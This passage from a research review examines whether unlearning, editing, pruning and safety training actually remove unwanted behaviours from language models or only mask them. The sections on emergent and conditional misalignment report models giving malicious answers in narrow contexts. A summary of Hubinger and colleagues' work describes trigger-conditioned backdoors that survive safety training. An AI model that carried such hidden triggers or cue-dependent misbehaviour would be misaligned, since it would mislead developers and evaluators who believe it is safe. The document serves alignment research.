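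The removal may have missed part of the basis. It may also have left the whole basis in place and only masked the behaviour.

If a behaviour persists after an attempt to remove it, another causal basis may have taken over without any change to the remaining weights. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where backup name mover heads contribute more after the name mover heads are removed.

A removed behaviour may also return because further training built a new basis for it. In that case, we can't infer from its return how many bases it had originally.

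The easiest first step in separating these cases is to test the model before any retraining, because later training cannot have produced a behaviour that is already back. If the behaviour is absent, it may be gone or masked. Researchers can then retrain the model and compare its learning speed with that of a model that never had the behaviour. If the altered model learns much faster, it probably still contains part of the old basis. Deeb and Roger (2024) warn in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning speed is hard to interpret without a reliable baseline of this kind.

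Researchers can locate the mechanism behind a recovered behaviour by measuring what each component contributes before the removal, straight after it, and after any retraining.

| Reason for the return | Behaviour before retraining | Relearning, compared with a model that never had the behaviour | Components responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removal missed part of the basis | present in some situations, or masked | faster | belonged to the original basis |
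| Another basis took over | present | not needed | contribute more straight after the removal |
| Training built a new basis | absent | about as fast | contribute more only after retraining |

### Hidden facts

Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for removing a fact. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should give no clue to which year the model had originally learned. In symbols,

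I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards, and I for mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimated it. They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Since the facts were independent, the retraining could not teach the model the ones it was tested on. If it answered those correctly more often than by guessing, the information must still have been in its weights. They measured

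recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both models tested on the held-back facts after the same retraining.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three methods of unlearning. One method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts, one disturbs its internal activations on prompts about them, and one trains it on random wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, such as the years of major events, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy under every method, when unlearning had lost it no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. In one series of runs with harsher unlearning, accuracy on other material fell as low as 25%, and the model still recovered most of the targeted facts.

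These results support the first reason. Two of the methods had cut accuracy sharply before the retraining, so no backup had made up for the loss by itself. The retraining did not teach the held-back facts, so it did not build a new basis for them. The facts had stayed in the weights, and unlearning had masked them.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test can detect masked facts by building a model that certainly contained some. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget dropped to 35%, although the first half of the network had not changed. Retraining the model on some of these birthdays brought its accuracy on the others back to 83%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, close to the 25%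 expected from guessing among four answers.

Facts from fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small dataset, were easier to remove. When the model had learned the invented birthdays this way, two of the three methods left recovery rates below 35%, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, though they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, experiments that add a harmful tendency by fine-tuning and then remove it may make tendencies acquired in a model's main training look easier to remove than they are.

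The test has two limits that matter for goals. It could fail to recover facts that are hidden separately, each in a different part of the network. It also needs many independent items, which a skill such as coding doesn't provide and a goal may not either. For example, if retraining a model to promote a company's products in shopping advice also made it promote them in code, the old goal might have resurfaced, or the model might have generalised from its new training.

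Unlearning research still relies heavily on models' outputs. *K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods that change the weights are usually evaluated on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions will reveal any remaining knowledge. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs, for instance by filtering its reasoning. These methods may mask an answer without affecting the model's internal representation of it.

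### Choosing which part to change

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprisingly little evidence that knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers remove it. The paper tested causal tracing, a common technique that looks for the parts of a model that restore a correct answer when the prompt is corrupted. The layers that causal tracing picked out did not help predict which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing a stored fact with a new one, and editing a different layer could work just as well.

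Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem lies in which components causal tracing finds. Earlier research suggested that models recall an athlete's sport in two stages. Some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick out the later components. If researchers edit only those, the sport is still in the residual stream, and the model can extract it by another route.

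One study changed the sports that three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, associated with 16 or 64 athletes. In one condition, it trained only the lookup layers. In others, it trained the same number of parameters chosen by output tracing. The edited models were then retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. They recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after output-traced edits, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

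They also trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal state. After output-traced edits, and before any retraining, the classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly at some early layers, so the removal had clearly missed part of the causal basis. Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, which strengthens the case for cutting a signal that several later routes share.

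The advantage did not appear in every test. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well. The relearning test was also informative only for the small groups of athletes, because on a broader set of facts the models relearned almost nothing, whichever parts the researchers had edited.

### Concepts that return after pruning

Deleting neurons is more drastic than editing weights, and it makes a new basis easier to recognise. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained what was left on the same task.

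In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the deletion reduced the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the names and applies fewer false labels. Two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915. Before the deletion, the neurons most sensitive to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that took on the concept had already responded to related words. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

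This return is mainly of the third kind. The model could barely do the task before retraining, so there was no backup to take over, and the retraining used examples of what the researchers had deleted. The speed of recovery is weaker evidence of a leftover basis than it may seem, because the model originally needed only three passes to learn the task. Lo and colleagues did not compare the model with an equally damaged one that had never learned to label names. The related neurons may have sped up the retraining, but a component that can easily learn a task is not a basis for doing it until it has learned it.

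Results from another small model, DistilGPT2, are harder to interpret. Deleting the neurons most associated with place names lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the ranking had found the neurons that mattered most, deleting them should have lowered the score more than random deletion did, though Lo and colleagues say the result fits their expectations. We can therefore learn little from this model's recovery about the removal of a concept.

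### Harmful tendencies that remain in some contexts

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a goal in these experiments because, like a goal, it affects behaviour in many different situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice.

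Emergent misalignment initially seemed easy to remove. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned version of GPT-4o further training on harmless examples. About 200 examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely on their test questions.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried the same remedy with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Adding an instruction that made the prompts look more like the original coding data raised the rate tenfold, though it was still only 0.41%. Most of those answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

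The models were not retrained between the test they passed and the one they failed, so training had not built a new basis for the behaviour. The harmless examples had probably weakened the tendency in ordinary conversation but left part of it in coding contexts, which is the first reason given earlier. The experiment did not examine the models' internal components, so it cannot show whether the same mechanism was at work in both contexts. Either way, a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have reported success.

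The gap between contexts was much larger when researchers mixed harmless examples into the training data from the start. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely but gave misaligned answers to some of the same questions when they mentioned fishing or the sea. These experiments tested prevention rather than removal, but they show that a broad tendency to give misaligned answers can come to depend on a narrow cue.

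*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes earlier experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The models became less disposed to misbehave without the trigger but remained disposed to misbehave when it appeared. This supports the first reason, because training that never includes the trigger can easily miss the mechanism that responds to it.

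### Evidence for a single main mechanism

Some work suggests that emergent misalignment has much less redundancy than GPT-2's name task. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each corresponding to a direction in the residual stream. They looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they settled on the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

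A single feature would be unlikely to have so much control if the disposition had several independent bases. But the disposition could still have several routes that all depend on one earlier signal, as A and B depend on U in the three-component system.

Subtracting a direction can also overshoot, as zero ablation did in Ahmad and colleagues' example. The misalignment may then disappear because researchers have pushed the model the other way, even if other components still support the misalignment. To show that the feature is *necessary*, researchers would have to set its contribution to zero and no lower.

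In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) searched the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for directions in its internal state that represent who is speaking, before making the model misaligned. The model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in its internal state gave a small set of these directions, called a subspace. Subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped far more than random ones would.

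Nadaf then removed whatever the residual stream contained along these directions, which is called projecting out the subspace. In a model that was already misaligned, this reduced misalignment by 36%, with an uncertainty range of about 17% to 52%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. So these directions contribute to the misalignment, but most of it remained without them.

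The rest may have come from components that had supported misalignment all along, or from components that contributed more once the subspace was removed. Nadaf points out that the projection may also have been too weak. A backup is more plausible here than in the other experiments because the behaviour persisted immediately, without any retraining. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare what the remaining components contribute with and without the projection, using the kind of measurement made in GPT-2.

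Three attempts to edit the weights afterwards failed more clearly. One changed the weights that write to the residual stream so that they would no longer write along the persona directions. To test the edit, Nadaf added those directions back in increasing amounts. A model that had lost the disposition should need a larger amount before misalignment reappeared, but the edited model needed the same amount as the unedited one. About 97% of the persona signal again lay within the subspace that the edit should have cleared.

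He argues that the edits targeted the wrong weights. In a related attempt, he removed a part of the weights that made up only 0.3% of the change from fine-tuning. On that reading, the removal missed the behaviour's causal basis. All three edits also used much the same method to translate the subspace into weights, so a different method might work better.

### Blocking the mechanism during training

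Projection had a much larger effect when Nadaf applied it throughout the fine-tuning that would otherwise have caused misalignment. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without projection and 27.5% with a random subspace. A second pass of training did not bring the misalignment back. This suggests that the misalignment needed the subspace to develop, but depended on it only partly once training had finished.

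The same projection also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, with its score for doing so falling from 0.902 to zero. The projection may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than a mechanism specific to broad misalignment. Nadaf studied only one model, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing emergent misalignment in many open models, so these results may not hold for other models.

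Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked a narrower target and kept more of the intended behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they identified 20 features in layer 20 that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for increasing those features:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × sum of max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For features that become less active in misaligned models, z and z₀ are swapped. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction, so the model can still change in other ways.

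With one setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. The model still gave the narrow bad advice nearly as often as without the penalty, and incoherent answers increased by less than three percentage points. Features found using bad financial advice also worked for medical, legal and other data. Restraining 20 features in one layer prevented most of the misalignment, which is evidence against extensive redundancy.

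But the misalignment gradually returned when fine-tuning continued for more passes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, layers after the block might have learned to work around it, or the model might have started using other directions in the blocked layer or earlier ones. The features still described the activity in layer 20 well, which makes a change of meaning less likely. The misalignment also returned when all later layers were frozen, so its return did not depend on changes in those layers.

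While the retrained model generated its answers, the researchers then replaced its internal state at layer 20 with the original model's. This eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal must already have been present by that layer. They searched again and found more features in the same layer that could control the misalignment. When they blocked both sets of features during another round of training, misalignment stayed lower than when they blocked only the first set.

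This is the best evidence for the third reason, because it combines a test before further training with an attempt to find the recovered mechanism. The alternative features could not produce much misalignment until training continued beyond one pass, so they may not have been backups in the original sense. Still, a behaviour that training can rebuild through several features is hard to remove permanently if the model keeps learning from similar data.

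Opposing a mechanism during training can worsen the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Nadaf reports a 2026 experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensated for the constant push by strengthening the tendency that the push opposed, and nothing held that tendency back once the push stopped.

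### Methods that do not locate a basis

Developers could avoid having to find every basis of an unwanted behaviour by filtering all examples of it out of the training data, though the model might still work it out from other material. Deeb and Roger consider filtering the data and repeating the original training impractical for dangerous knowledge, because the datasets are so large. Incomplete filtering may also do less than developers expect, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in coding contexts even when insecure code made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

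Another approach, inoculation prompting, keeps the data but adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, for instance by saying that it is allowed. Developers hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that this largely works on standard tests, but that the instruction can become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 itself had written the false training answers, and about 22% if another model had written them.

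Gradient routing gives developers more control over where in a network a behaviour develops. It restricts the weight changes caused by selected training data to a part of the network chosen in advance, which developers can then delete without having to search for the behaviour's basis. But the method depends on labelling the relevant data correctly, and a behaviour that the model also learns from unlabelled data could develop anywhere.

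In distillation after unlearning, developers apply unlearning to a model and then train a new network to imitate its outputs. A fact that remains in the old model's weights but never appears in its outputs should not be copied, so distillation could turn masking into something much closer to removal. It would be less reliable for conditional misalignment, because the new network could learn the bad behaviour if the training prompts happened to elicit it.
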